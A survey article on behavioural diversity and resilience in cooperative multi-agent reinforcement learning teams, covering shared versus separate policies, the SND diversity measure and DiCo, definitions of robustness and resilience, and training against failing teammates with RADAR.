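# Behavioural diversity and resilience in cooperative agent teams

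## Cooperative agent teams, shared policies and behavioural diversity

A cooperative agent team is a group of artificial agents, such as robots, simulated vehicles or computer programs, that work towards a common goal. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Policies are now usually neural networks. A team is homogeneous if every agent runs the same policy and heterogeneous if agents run different policies. Behavioural diversity is the degree to which the agents would act differently given the same observation.

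Most learned teams are homogeneous, because one policy takes less experience to train than many. But some roboticists and machine-learning researchers argue that teams whose members behave differently keep working better when sensors are noisy, conditions change or a member breaks down.

### How a team learns

Most experiments on this question use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents begin with more or less random behaviour and improve by trial and error. Shaw (2023), in *Evaluating Benefits of Heterogeneity in Constrained Multi-Agent Learning*, describes this process as a cycle. The environment has a state, s, which includes everything that matters to the task, such as the agents' positions and speeds and the locations of obstacles. Each agent i receives only part of this information as an observation, oᵢ, which might contain just its own speed and its distance from a goal.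 Its policy, πᵢ, converts the observation into a probability distribution over actions (for a robot, often a bell curve centred on the force it should apply). The agent draws its action, aᵢ, from that distribution. The agents' actions and the laws of physics together produce the next state. The team then receives a reward, a single number that scores what just happened, and the cycle repeats.

This arrangement is called a partially observable Markov game. It is partially observable because the agents' observations are incomplete, and Markov because the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and actions. In the general game each agent may have its own reward, but in the cooperative version all agents share one. The aim is then to find the policies π₁, …, πₙ that maximise the expected discounted sum of this shared reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 (often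 0.99) and makes later rewards count less.

During training, a program runs many episodes of the task and adjusts the numerical weights of the policy network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the policy can adapt to a disturbance that occurs during training but not to one that occurs only after deployment.

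### One network for every agent

Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of organising this training. A central controller can use every agent's observations to choose every agent's action, but the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the team. Each agent can instead train its own policy. This makes specialised roles easier to learn, but the agents don't learn from one another's experience, each added agent requires more memory and computation, and each agent has to learn while its teammates' behaviour keeps changing.

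The remaining option is parameter sharing, which trains one network on all agents' experience and runs a copy in every agent. With eight agents, each episode gives the network eight agents' worth of experience. Gupta and colleagues found this the most scalable of the three options, and used it to train 200 pursuers in a simulated chase where at least 16 had to converge on a target to catch it. Copies of one network can still do different things at the same moment, since each receives its own observation. Gupta and colleagues also added an agent index to that observation, a fixed number that lets the shared policy tell agents apart.

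The gain in speed from sharing a network is clearest on a task where diversity doesn't help. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) trained agents to travel to the same goal. Teams with a shared network reached the same final reward as teams with separate networks, but much sooner.

Parameter sharing does worse when agents need to do different jobs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a team of robots running a restaurant. Cooks gain from sharing a network because they don't each have to learn how to chop. But cooks and waiters have almost nothing in common, so a single network for both jobs becomes a bottleneck. Christianos and colleagues tested this with ten agents that each had to travel to a landmark of its assigned colour, which it could not observe.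 With separate networks, each agent only has to learn one destination. A plain shared network cannot work, since nothing in the observation indicates the colour. Adding an agent index to the shared network gives it the information it needs, but its performance still fell sharply with as few as three colours. Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours did not solve the problem. Christianos and colleagues attribute this to interference, where updates made for one group of agents overwrite what another group needs.

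More recent comparisons show the same split. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, ran each method five times on several standard benchmarks. Full sharing beat separate networks in a foraging game and in simulated StarCraft battles, where agents mostly do well by heading for nearby food or firing at the nearest enemy. Separate networks beat full sharing in simulated robots whose body parts belong to different agents (one agent moves the front legs, another the hind legs). This is nearly inevitable because all agents in this benchmark receive the same observation, so a shared policy without an index has no basis for treating front and hind legs differently. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that sharing helped in a traffic task with interchangeable agents and helped less in tasks where agents have specialised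 roles, including voltage control.

Many methods fall between the two extremes. Some share only certain layers of the network, some share weights within groups of similar agents, and others, such as *Prism*, give each agent its own small adjustment to common weights. All are meant to keep the speed of sharing while letting behaviour vary.

### Differences of body, behaviour and goal

"Diversity" can mean several things in a robot team, and evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) proposed the classification that most of this literature uses in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*. A team is physically heterogeneous if its members differ in hardware or physical constraints, such as a small, agile drone with a short battery life and a large, slow ground robot. It is behaviourally heterogeneous if its members can respond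 differently to the same input. Either can occur without the other, since robots with different sensors may share one behavioural model and mechanically identical robots may run different ones.

Behavioural heterogeneity can be divided further by whether the agents share an objective. Two identical drones monitoring a site may share one objective and still behave differently, with one surveying from a distance and directing the other to spots that need a closer look. In a search-and-rescue team, one robot may behave differently because its sole task is to clear debris while the others search. In reinforcement learning, a different objective means a different reward function. The coloured-landmark experiment is of the second kind, since each group of agents earned its reward at a different place. It shows that a shared network has difficulty serving several goals at once, but it provides less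 evidence on whether agents with a single common goal should act differently, which is the harder and more interesting question.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the split into physical and behavioural lacks a mathematical definition. They instead derive five types from the components of the Markov game. Agents can differ in what they observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect the environment, what rewards them, and their policies. Under their definition, two agents have different policies if they would respond to even one observation with different action probabilities. The definition also counts agents with different action or observation spaces as having different policies, which blurs the older scheme's distinction between physical and behavioural differences. The older scheme is more useful for questions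 about resilience because it isolates behaviour, which a designer can change without building new robots.

### Two linked robots and two gaps

The simulated task that Bettini, Shankar and Prorok call Different Size Joint Passage illustrates what a shared policy can and cannot do. A rigid bar, with a pivot at each end, joins a large robot to a small one. They face a wall with a large gap and a small gap, always the same distance apart. The pair must pass through with the bar parallel to the wall, each robot using the gap that matches its size, and then line up with a goal on the far side. The bar starts at right angles to the wall, so the robots must rotate it, and the direction of rotation determines which robot meets which gap. The simulator shuffles the order of the gaps and of the robots at the start of every episode.

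Each robot observes its own velocity and its position relative to each gap and to the goal, and communicates these to its partner. It does not observe the sizes of the robots or the gaps. The team shares one reward, which rises as the robots bring the bar, correctly turned, to the middle of the passage and then to the goal, and falls with every collision.

With separate policies the team solves the task: the large robot goes to the large gap and the small robot to the small one. The robots' sizes never appear in their observations, but each network only ever controls one body, so it learns which gap fits that body. With a shared policy the team never gets through. The policy could use the robots' different positions to send them to different gaps, but it can't match robots to gaps by size, because none of its inputs depend on size. Guessing might get the team through about half the time,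 but wrong guesses caused collisions in training, and the shared policy learned not to cross at all. Bettini and colleagues saw this in four training runs, and again in three more when they reused the task to test SND, a numerical measure of behavioural diversity. SND fell during training, apparently because the robots need to behave differently only while they sort out which gap is whose, and after that the same behaviour works for both.

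*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) defines the heterogeneity gain as the best reward a team can reach when its agents may act differently, minus the best it can reach when all must act alike. In the paper's experiments, the measured gain disappeared as the agents' observations grew richer, because identical networks with enough information can take different roles. Likewise, in the passage task, a shared policy that could observe the robots' sizes would have the information it needs to assign the gaps. An agent index might also be enough if the large robot always had the same number. The comparison did not include a shared policy with either input.

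The task shows that some jobs need agents that behave differently, but because it involves no disturbance, it does not test whether such agents also cope better when something goes wrong.

### From ant colonies to the present claim

The idea that diverse teams would hold up better is older than deep learning, and much of its appeal comes from biology. *DART* (Ayanian, 2018), which sets out a research programme for robot teams with varied controllers, collects several examples. Ant colonies with a mixture of foraging types respond faster when the environment fluctuates. In certain species, groups that mix aggressive and docile members do better than uniform groups. Mixtures also have drawbacks, since overly aggressive ants sometimes attack their nestmates.

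Roboticists had begun to study the question in the 1990s. *Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) simulated soccer between teams of four mechanically identical robots. Each learning robot chose among three ready-made skills (go to the ball, get behind it, drop back) depending on whether it was already behind the ball. When the whole team shared each reward or penalty, the robots tended to settle on different policies, and they beat a hand-coded opponent by 6 points to 4 on average. When only the robot nearest the ball received the reward or penalty, they converged on identical policies and lost by 4 to 6. This comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the two kinds of team also learned from different rewards, and a robot rewarded only for goals scored near it has little reason to defend. *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch's later study of robots that gather objects,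 found that homogeneous teams did best.

Ayanian also describes work from 2004 by Li and colleagues on robots that pull sticks out of the ground, a job that takes two robots per stick. If there are fewer robots than sticks, every robot can end up holding a stick and waiting, with none free to help. Swarms in which each robot learned its own waiting time did better than swarms with one common waiting time. These studies measured team performance under normal conditions. Balch's simulated soccer players, for example, had perfect sensors.

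Researchers now go further and claim that behaviourally diverse teams are more resilient. This combines two claims that rest on different reasoning.

Agents that share a policy can take different roles only by inferring from their observations which agent should play which role. Noise, meaning random error in those observations, can disrupt this inference. An agent with its own policy has its role built into its weights. Bettini and colleagues tested this directly by comparing separate and shared policies on the same tasks, in simulation and on real robots. They call the result "resilience", though they measured how well performance holds up while the noise lasts, which engineers would usually call robustness.

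The other concerns failure. Ayanian argues that designers make one set of assumptions about the environment, optimise one controller for it, and load that controller onto every robot. If the environment violates the assumptions, every robot is running the same ill-suited controller, and "it is possible that all of them will fail". Controllers built on varied assumptions would leave some robots able to carry on. *DART* supports this argument only with analogy and results on related problems, and it reports no test of diverse and uniform teams whose robots break down.

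There is also reason to think that one of the two claims could be true without the other. Bettini and colleagues warn at the end of *System Neural Diversity* that highly specialised agents cannot swap roles, so a team without spare members for each role may suffer when an agent develops a fault. Sensor noise cannot change a role that is fixed in an agent's weights, but a teammate cannot take over that role when it needs to.

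## How behavioural diversity is measured and controlled

Testing whether diverse teams are more resilient requires measuring how diverse a team is. System Neural Diversity (SND), which Bettini and colleagues proposed, does this by comparing the policies' outputs. Comparing the networks' weights doesn't work, because networks with quite different weights can behave identically. Hu and colleagues' yes-or-no definition can't show how diverse a team is either, because a difference on one observation is enough for two policies to count as different, and almost any two separately trained networks would meet that condition.

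### From observations to a single number

To calculate SND, researchers first run the team through many episodes and record everything the agents observe. They prefer real episodes to randomly generated inputs because a network's response to a situation that never came up in training may be meaningless. They then give each observation to every agent's policy to find out what each agent would have done in that position. This works only if all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, so SND can't directly compare a drone with a wheeled robot that has different controls.

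For each observation, a policy outputs a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over each dimension of the action, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. SND compares two agents' curves by their Wasserstein distance, W₂, which reflects the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where moving probability costs more the further it goes. When the dimensions of the action are independent, the distance has a simple closed form, which Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write as

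W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)) = √( ‖μᵢ(o) − μⱼ(o)‖² + ‖σᵢ(o) − σⱼ(o)‖² )

If one agent's force has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.4, and another's has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.

A more common way to compare distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts samples drawn from the other. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it equals (μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 2σ². Trained policies tend to become nearly deterministic, so σ shrinks towards zero and the KL divergence grows without limit. Two agents whose mean actions are 0.1 apart have a KL divergence of 0.5 when σ is 0.1 and of 50 when σ is 0.01, although their behaviour differs by about the same amount. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 in both cases. Unlike the KL divergence, it also obeys the triangle inequality, so two agents that are both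 close to a third cannot be far from each other.

The last step takes two averages. The behavioural distance between agents i and j, written d(i, j), is the average of W₂ over all the sampled observations. SND is the average of d(i, j) over all pairs in a team of n agents:

SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs with i < j

SND is zero if all the policies are identical on every sampled observation, and it has no fixed upper limit. It is measured in the units of the action, so a value of 1 can be large in one task and small in another.

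Bettini and colleagues illustrated the measure with four agents, each rewarded for reaching an assigned goal. When all four goals were different, the behavioural distance between every pair of agents was about 1.4 to 1.5. When two agents shared a goal, the distance between them fell to 0.15, and when all four shared one, every distance was below 0.1. The team earned the same reward in every case, so the change in behaviour could not have been detected from reward alone.

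One drawback of SND is that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the team size. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) reduces the computation by comparing only a random sample of pairs. In a training run with 100 agents (4,950 pairs), sampling a tenth of the pairs gave nearly the same value as the full calculation in about a tenth of the time. Ray also objects that SND gives equal weight to pairs that never interact. Averaging only over neighbours avoids this, but the result can then be zero even when distant members of the team behave quite differently.

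### Larger teams and duplicate agents

SND is the average behavioural distance over all pairs of agents. If a team has two agents at distance x and a third joins at distance x from both, SND stays at x, although one could argue that three kinds of behaviour are more diverse than two. Averaging over pairs makes it possible to compare teams of different sizes.

SND does change when agents duplicate one another. Take n agents in k equal groups, with identical behaviour inside each group and distance x between any two groups. Each group has n/k members, so two groups form (n/k)² mixed pairs. There are k(k − 1)/2 ways to choose two groups, which gives n²(k − 1)/2k pairs at distance x, and all other pairs are at distance 0. Dividing the total distance by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives

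SND = x · n(k − 1) / (k(n − 1))

With x = 2, two agents in two groups have an SND of 2. Four agents in two groups have four mixed pairs out of six, so their SND is 8/6, or 1.33. For eight agents in two groups, it is 1.14. SND falls as groups gain members and rises as the number of groups increases.

Balch's earlier measure, hierarchic social entropy (HSE), behaves differently. It sorts agents into groups whose members are within some threshold distance l of each other, and calculates the Shannon entropy of the grouping, E(l) = −Σ pₕ log₂ pₕ, where pₕ is the share of agents in group h. Entropy is zero when everyone is in one group and highest when every agent is alone. Since the choice of threshold is arbitrary, HSE adds up the entropy over all thresholds:

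HSE = ∫₀^∞ E(l) dl

If n agents are all at distance x from each other, each forms its own cluster at every threshold below x, and they all form one cluster above it, so their hierarchic social entropy (HSE) is x · log₂ n. HSE therefore keeps rising as equally distant agents join. For two equal-sized groups of identical agents a distance x apart, the entropy is 1 at every threshold below x, so HSE is x regardless of group size.

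Bettini and colleagues checked this on the navigation task, first with a separate goal for each agent and then with two goals, each shared by half the team. The table shows averages over four training runs for the separate goals and six for the shared ones.

| Agents | SND, one goal each | HSE, one goal each | SND, two goals | HSE, two goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
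| 3 | 1.46 | 2.50 | – | – |
| 4 | 1.43 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 3.86 | – | – |
| 6 | 1.42 | 4.32 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.44 | 4.77 | – | – |
| 8 | 1.43 | 5.21 | 0.81 | 1.91 |

The results match the theory well. With x = 1.49, the formula predicts an SND of 0.99, 0.89 and 0.85 for four, six and eight agents with two goals. HSE should have stayed constant in that experiment but rose slightly because agents with the same goal learned similar but not identical policies.

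The second property makes SND only a weak measure of behavioural redundancy, which is how Bettini and colleagues describe it and what an engineer worried about failures would want to measure. With two equal groups a distance x apart, SND cannot fall below x/2, and it is already close to that with eight agents. When x is 2, going from four members per role to forty lowers it only from 1.14 to 1.01. A low SND can also mean either that agents have duplicates or that they are all slightly different. For example, SND is 1.33 both for four agents in two identical pairs at distance 2 and for four agents that are all 1.33 apart, where no agent has a duplicate. HSE differs between these two teams (2 against 2.67), so it makes sense to report both measures.

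### Setting diversity to a chosen level

Researchers can also use SND to fix a team's diversity in advance. Many earlier methods encouraged agents to differ by adding a bonus to the reward. This changes what the agents optimise, and the designer can't tell beforehand how much diversity will result. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) introduced Diversity Control (DiCo), which leaves the reward unchanged and builds the diversity constraint into the policies.

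DiCo gives each agent a policy made of two parts. One is a shared network, s, trained on everyone's experience. The other is a small network of the agent's own, δᵢ, whose output is added to the shared one after rescaling:

πᵢ(o) = s(o) + (T / D) · δᵢ(o)

T is the SND that the designer wants, and D is the SND of the individual outputs alone. Suppose two agents receive a shared output of 0.3 and have individual outputs of +0.1 and −0.1, so D is 0.2. If T is 1, DiCo multiplies the individual outputs by 5, and the agents' actions become 0.8 and −0.2, which are 1 apart.

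This always works because s(o) is the same for two agents facing the same observation, so it cancels out of the difference between their actions. What remains is (T/D) times the difference between δᵢ(o) and δⱼ(o). The factor T/D is the same for every pair and observation, so it can be taken outside both averages, and the team's SND is (T/D) · D = T. With T set to zero, DiCo reduces to ordinary parameter sharing.

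DiCo estimates D from recent training experience and updates the estimate as the policies change. After training, the scaling factor stays fixed. DiCo therefore keeps the team at its target diversity on observations like those in training, but a disturbance that produces unfamiliar observations could push the actual diversity above or below the target.

Because the diversity target is an average over observations, agents can behave very differently in some situations and alike in others. Bettini and colleagues showed this with two agents that had to reach two different goals. With a target of zero, both agents settled halfway between the goals. With higher targets, they learned to act differently between the goals, where they needed to go in opposite directions, and similarly where both goals lay in the same direction.

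Forcing more diversity than agents develop by themselves can also improve performance. In a game of tag, two chasers with unconstrained policies reached an SND of about 0.3 and ran after the evader. With a target SND of 0.6, they learned to split up around obstacles and cut off escape routes, and their reward nearly doubled.

### Too little and too much

The clearest demonstration of an ideal level of diversity is Differential Steering, a rowing task that Bettini and colleagues designed so that they could work out that level in advance. Two agents sit on each side of a boat, and each applies a force between −1 and 1. A forward push turns the boat one way from the left side and the other way from the right. The agents know the boat's target heading and observe its current one, but they don't observe which side they are on. The best solution is for the two sides to push in opposite directions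 as hard as they can, so the team should form two groups of two at a behavioural distance of 2. This gives an SND of 1.33 by the formula above.

The experiment compared teams held to diversity targets of 0.5, 1.33 and 2 with teams using unconstrained separate policies and teams using a shared policy, with three runs of each. The team with a target of 1.33 earned the highest reward. Unconstrained agents ended up behaving much like that team but took longer to get there. Targets of 0.5 and 2 both lowered the reward. A shared policy with an agent index could in principle give each side its own action, but it also earned less. Bettini and colleagues suggest that the network struggled to switch abruptly between two opposite behaviours when only the index changed.

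An SND target of 0.5 was too low. If agents on the same side act identically, the two sides can be only 0.75 apart on average at that SND, far less than the 2 they need. A target of 2 is impossible to meet with permitted mean forces, because four forces between −1 and 1 can't have an average pairwise distance above 1.33. Agents can still reach a measured SND of 2 with outputs outside the permitted range, which the simulator cuts back to the limit, or by differing in how random their actions are. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity* describes the first method and adds a penalty against it. The rowing result for a target of 2 therefore shows what happens when the target is unreachable, and is weaker evidence about teams that really are too diverse.

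Bettini and colleagues gave two agents the same goal, so the best policy was for both to head straight there. Reward fell steadily as the diversity target rose. The agents met the target by behaving differently from each other far from the goal, where this did the least damage. At a target of 1 this no longer worked, and only one agent reached the goal.

Choosing a target is the main practical difficulty, since in most tasks no one can derive it beforehand. Patel and Jerath adjust the target during a single training run, which avoids training a team at each of several targets and keeping the best. Their program raises and lowers the target slightly, checks how reward changes, and shifts the target in the better direction. With three agents and three separate goals, the target settled at an SND of about 1.2 to 1.3. It settled at about 0.8 with two goals and near zero with one.

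Patel and Jerath also had three agents balance a package on a platform while carrying it to a goal, a task where acting alike works best. Their method kept diversity low. Agents with unconstrained policies became more diverse during training while their reward fell, and their performance collapsed with the heaviest package.

### Differences that don't help

The balancing result shows that a high SND doesn't mean that a team performs well. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) reports the same for simulated soccer. In five-a-side games where players could kick, teams with unconstrained diversity reached very high SND values and failed to learn the game. In two-a-side games without kicking, an SND target of 0.2 gave better results than 0.1 or 0.5.

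SND measures differences in action, but agents can act differently while contributing the same thing. Two robots might reach the same spot by different routes, which raises SND without giving the team any new ability. Conversely, a small difference in action at one critical moment may decide the outcome. *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of three neural networks that jointly control a single system. Its action-based scores showed that the networks chose different actions in the same states, but not that the differences were complementary or that the group needed them.

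Averaging pairwise distances also hides the structure of a team. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity* gives the example that 4, 4 and 1 have the same mean as 3, 3 and 3. In a team of three, the first set of distances describes two similar agents and an outlier, and the second describes three equally distinct agents. The full table of pairwise distances helps identify which agent would be hardest to replace. In the five-a-side games, it showed that one player, the goalkeeper, behaved very differently from all the others.

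SND also gives every team with one shared policy a score of zero, even if its members play different roles, because each would act the same way in another's position. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with the related problem of teams whose agents switch behaviours as events unfold. It replaces SND with a measure of how different the available behaviours are, regardless of which agent is using which.

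Another approach defines diversity by what agents achieve. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) calculates three distances between agents and averages each over all pairs. The first compares their actions, as SND does. The second compares their trajectories, including how much their observations overlap, so it can be large even for agents with the same policy. The third compares their contributions, using learned estimates of how much future reward each agent's actions bring. In StarCraft battles, contributions differed much less in a team of four identical units than in a team of four different ones. Each distance also informs a different design choice. For example, a large action-based distance favours separate policies, whereas a large trajectory-based distance favours having agents act on their own observations without sharing them.

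Measures based on outcomes can be circular. In their 2004 work on stick-pulling robots, Li and colleagues counted differences as specialisation only to the extent that they went along with better team performance. This rules out useless variety, but it makes the measure unsuitable for testing whether diversity improves performance, because a link between the two is partly built in. SND avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reward. Finding out whether differences improve performance then requires a separate comparison of rewards, as Amir and colleagues do with the heterogeneity gain.

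Hu and colleagues look at the causes of diversity as well as the behaviour itself. Their heterogeneity distance applies one formula to each of their five types of difference:

dᵢⱼ = ∫ D[Fᵢ(·|x), Fⱼ(·|x)] · p(x) dx

F is the function of interest, such as the agents' policy, their reward or the way the environment moves them. D is a distance between two distributions, and p(x) is how often the situation x comes up. If F is the policy, the result is close to the pairwise distance in SND. Hu and colleagues train a network to compress each agent's function into a standard bell curve and take the Wasserstein distance between those curves, whereas SND compares outputs directly. This allows them to handle functions with no convenient formula, but the resulting number doesn't correspond to any physical unit.

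The method was tested on four agents in two groups that had to travel to landmarks. In separate versions of the task, the groups differed in the order of their observations, their top speed, whether they attracted or repelled nearby objects, or which landmarks they had to reach. In each version, the distance for that type of difference identified it correctly. A combined distance, which covered everything about the agents' circumstances, identified the two groups early in training, before their policies had diverged. It gave consistent results whether or not the agents shared a network. Policy distance can't do that, because sharing a network keeps policies the same even where the task calls for different ones.

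Hu and colleagues then used the combined distance to decide which agents should share a network, regrouping them periodically. The method matched or beat the alternatives on all their tasks, although it trained at about 70% of the speed of full sharing. In one easy StarCraft battle with three types of unit, the agents moved towards the same policy, while in a harder version the groups closely matched the unit types. Physical differences between agents therefore don't always make different behaviour worthwhile.

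Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, define differences between agents by the task rather than by any particular policy. They count two agents as the same type if swapping them, and relabelling states, observations and actions to match, would not change the value of any possible set of policies. Agents' types are therefore fixed before training begins. Agents can be of different types even when they share a reward, and agents of the same type can still learn to behave differently. The soccer players, for example, had identical bodies and a common reward, but one became the goalkeeper.

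## How resilience to failures and noise is measured

To find out whether the behavioural differences that SND measures make a team more resilient, researchers also need to measure how well the team copes with failures and noise. They use several measures, which can rank the same two teams in opposite orders.

### Holding up and recovering

Engineers usually separate robustness, how well a system keeps working during a disturbance, from resilience, how well it recovers afterwards. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines each as an expected return, the discounted sum of rewards that agents are trained to maximise.

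Let u be one disturbance, such as sensor noise of a given strength, from the set U of disturbances the team might meet, and let π stand for the policies of all the agents. Robustness is the expected return when the episode starts as usual, in a state s₀ drawn from the normal starting distribution ρ₀, and the disturbance is present while the team acts:

J_robust(π) = E(u ∼ U) E(s₀ ∼ ρ₀) E(π, u) [ Σ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ ]

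Resilience is the expected return when the episode starts in sᵤ, a state in which the disturbance left the team, and nothing disturbs the team from then on:

J_resilience(π) = E(u ∼ U) E(sᵤ ∼ ρᵤ) E(π) [ Σ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ = sᵤ ]

Here ρᵤ is the distribution of such states, and the sum begins when the disturbance ends. In a power grid, robustness would be how much of the supply survives an earthquake, and resilience would be how well the grid restores the rest after the shaking stops.

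Some policies recover from almost any starting state but fail under a steady push or constant sensor noise, because small errors keep leading them to choose the wrong action. Others tolerate constant noise but cannot continue from an unusual position, often because they rarely encountered one in training.

The resilience formula has two weaknesses. Each team starts its recovery from the state its own policy led to, so a high score may mean either that the team recovers well or that the disturbance hardly affected it. The formula also combines the speed of recovery into a single sum instead of reporting it separately. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, measure how long a team takes to return to acting well and how long it then continues to do so. They apply both measures to the agents' beliefs about their surroundings as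 well as to their actions, since a team that misjudges its situation can only recover by luck.

Many papers on multi-agent learning use "resilience" and "robustness" interchangeably. *Empirical Study* criticises two papers by Phan and colleagues on failing agents for this, because their titles refer to resilience but their methods come from work on robustness.

### Foreseen and unforeseen disturbances

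*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of multi-robot systems, distinguishes robustness from resilience differently. It defines a robust team as one that withstands disturbances its designers modelled, without changing its structure. A resilient team also overcomes disturbances that nobody modelled, by adapting or reorganising itself. This distinction depends more on the kind of disturbance and the team's response than on when the measurement takes place.

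Their taxonomy classifies disturbances, which they call stressors, in two ways. A stressor is stochastic if the designers have a statistical model of it, such as a bell curve for sensor error, and out-of-distribution if it falls outside their models. It is also either targeted or untargeted. Targeted stressors come from someone with their own aims, hostile or not, such as a human driver who shares a road with automated cars.

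The taxonomy then sorts countermeasures by when the system fixes its description of the stressor. Let f be the team's performance, x its decisions and φ that description (for a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation).

| Approach | What the system optimises | Stressors it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-operative | x, for a φ fixed beforehand: max f(x given φ) | Stochastic only |
| Intra-operative | x and φ together, during the mission: max f(x, φ) | Both |
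| Post-operative | φ, from records of past missions | Both |

A pre-operative team takes the same precautions whether or not trouble occurs. If its designers prepared it for five attackers, it behaves as if there were five even when there are none. It can't handle an out-of-distribution stressor, because any stressor its designers had modelled would by definition count as stochastic instead.

Most of the learned teams in this literature are pre-operative, since their weights stay fixed after training. An agent that sees a stopped teammate can still take over its position if it learned to do so in training, so a team with fixed weights can score well on the resilience formula. Under Prorok and colleagues' definition, the same team would count as resilient only if it coped with something outside its designers' model.

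Experiments in which agents keep learning after the disturbance need a separate category, because their scores partly measure learning speed and depend on how many further episodes the experimenter allows. A shared network learns from every agent's experience, so it might recover sooner than separate networks even if its behaviour was no more robust when the disturbance began.

### Ways to disturb a team

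Noise can enter a team's observations, its actions or the physics of its environment, for example when robots turn out heavier than they were in simulation. It can be random, or an attacking program can choose it to do the most damage. One attack method uses the policy network's gradients to find the small change in an observation that most alters the agent's action. Another trains a second policy to mislead the first.

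Experimenters also choose how many agents to disturb. Strong noise on one agent poses a different problem from weak noise on every agent, because the teammates still observe the scene clearly and may be able to compensate.

The timing of the noise matters just as much. Agents trained with noise can learn to allow for it, for instance by keeping farther from obstacles. If noise appears only at deployment, the test measures the tolerance the team acquired without such training. An experiment that adds noise from the start of training therefore also tests which kind of team learns better from noisy data.

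Tests of agent failure differ in what the failed agent does:

- **It vanishes.** The team shrinks, and the experimenter has to decide what the other agents' networks receive in place of its position and speed. Zeros may look like a teammate standing at the origin, so the substitute value can do damage of its own.
- **It freezes.** The body stays where it stopped. In a narrow corridor, this can be worse than losing the agent altogether.
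- **It acts at random.** This stands for a faulty motor or a broken controller.
- **It acts against the team.** This stands for an attack, or for the most harmful fault that could occur.

Phan and colleagues add a milder case, in which an agent works properly but behaves unfamiliarly because someone has updated its software.

Measured resilience also depends on which agent fails. In a team of mechanically identical robots with one policy, this matters little, apart from differences in the robots' positions. In a diverse team, losing the goalkeeper may reduce performance far more than losing one of several similar players. A test that always disables the same agent can make a diverse team look much more or less resilient than it is, so experimenters should disable each agent in turn.

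### Failing teammates in RADAR and MARTA

Two training methods show how researchers put failing agents into practice. Both train teams against the failures they will face.

*Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called RADAR. Each agent has two policies, a protagonist that works for the team and an antagonist that represents the agent after it fails. The antagonists receive the negative of the protagonists' reward, so they learn to do as much harm as possible.

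Training runs in 4,000 phases of ten episodes. At the start of each phase, the program draws the share of antagonists at random between 0 and 1, then randomly picks which agents are antagonists in each episode. It updates the protagonists after one phase and the antagonists after the next. Because the number of working agents keeps changing, RADAR estimates the team's future reward by adding up one estimate per agent, which works for any number of agents.

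*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method from the same group that kept the share of antagonists fixed. Even with a fixed share, training against every combination of failed agents is infeasible. With 16 agents and a quarter of them failing, each agent could face 1,365 different sets of failed teammates. Sampling the combinations at random avoids that problem, and choosing the share at random avoids having to guess how many agents will fail. In a simulated factory with four agents, the RADAR variant trained without antagonists did better on average than the one trained with half the agents as antagonists, but with 16 agents the variant trained with antagonists was clearly better.

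RADAR rounds the number of antagonists up, so any share above zero produces at least one. Under the published algorithm, a team of four is equally likely to contain one, two, three or four antagonists, and almost never trains without any. This may partly explain why RADAR did slightly worse than ordinary cooperative methods when all its partners were working properly.

Phan and colleagues tested teams of four and eight agents in a hunting game, and of four and 16 in the factory, where agents carry out tasks at machines connected by conveyor belts. Each method faced the same test agents, which came from separate training runs. In one set of tests, half of the team consisted of unfamiliar but cooperative agents. In the others, a quarter, half or three quarters were antagonists, which can block the entrance in the factory. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of working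 agents. If 12 of 16 agents fail and three of the remaining four finish their tasks, the team scores 75%, the same as a full team in which 12 finish. The score therefore measures how well the working agents do, but not total output, which would probably matter more to a factory owner.

Over 20 training runs, RADAR had the best worst-case score in every setting except the smallest hunting game, where three cooperative methods matched it. Those methods did especially badly with antagonists in the 16-agent factory, worse than in the four-agent one, even though a larger team has more agents to compensate. The comparison may favour RADAR somewhat, because Phan and colleagues also used a version of RADAR to train the test antagonists.

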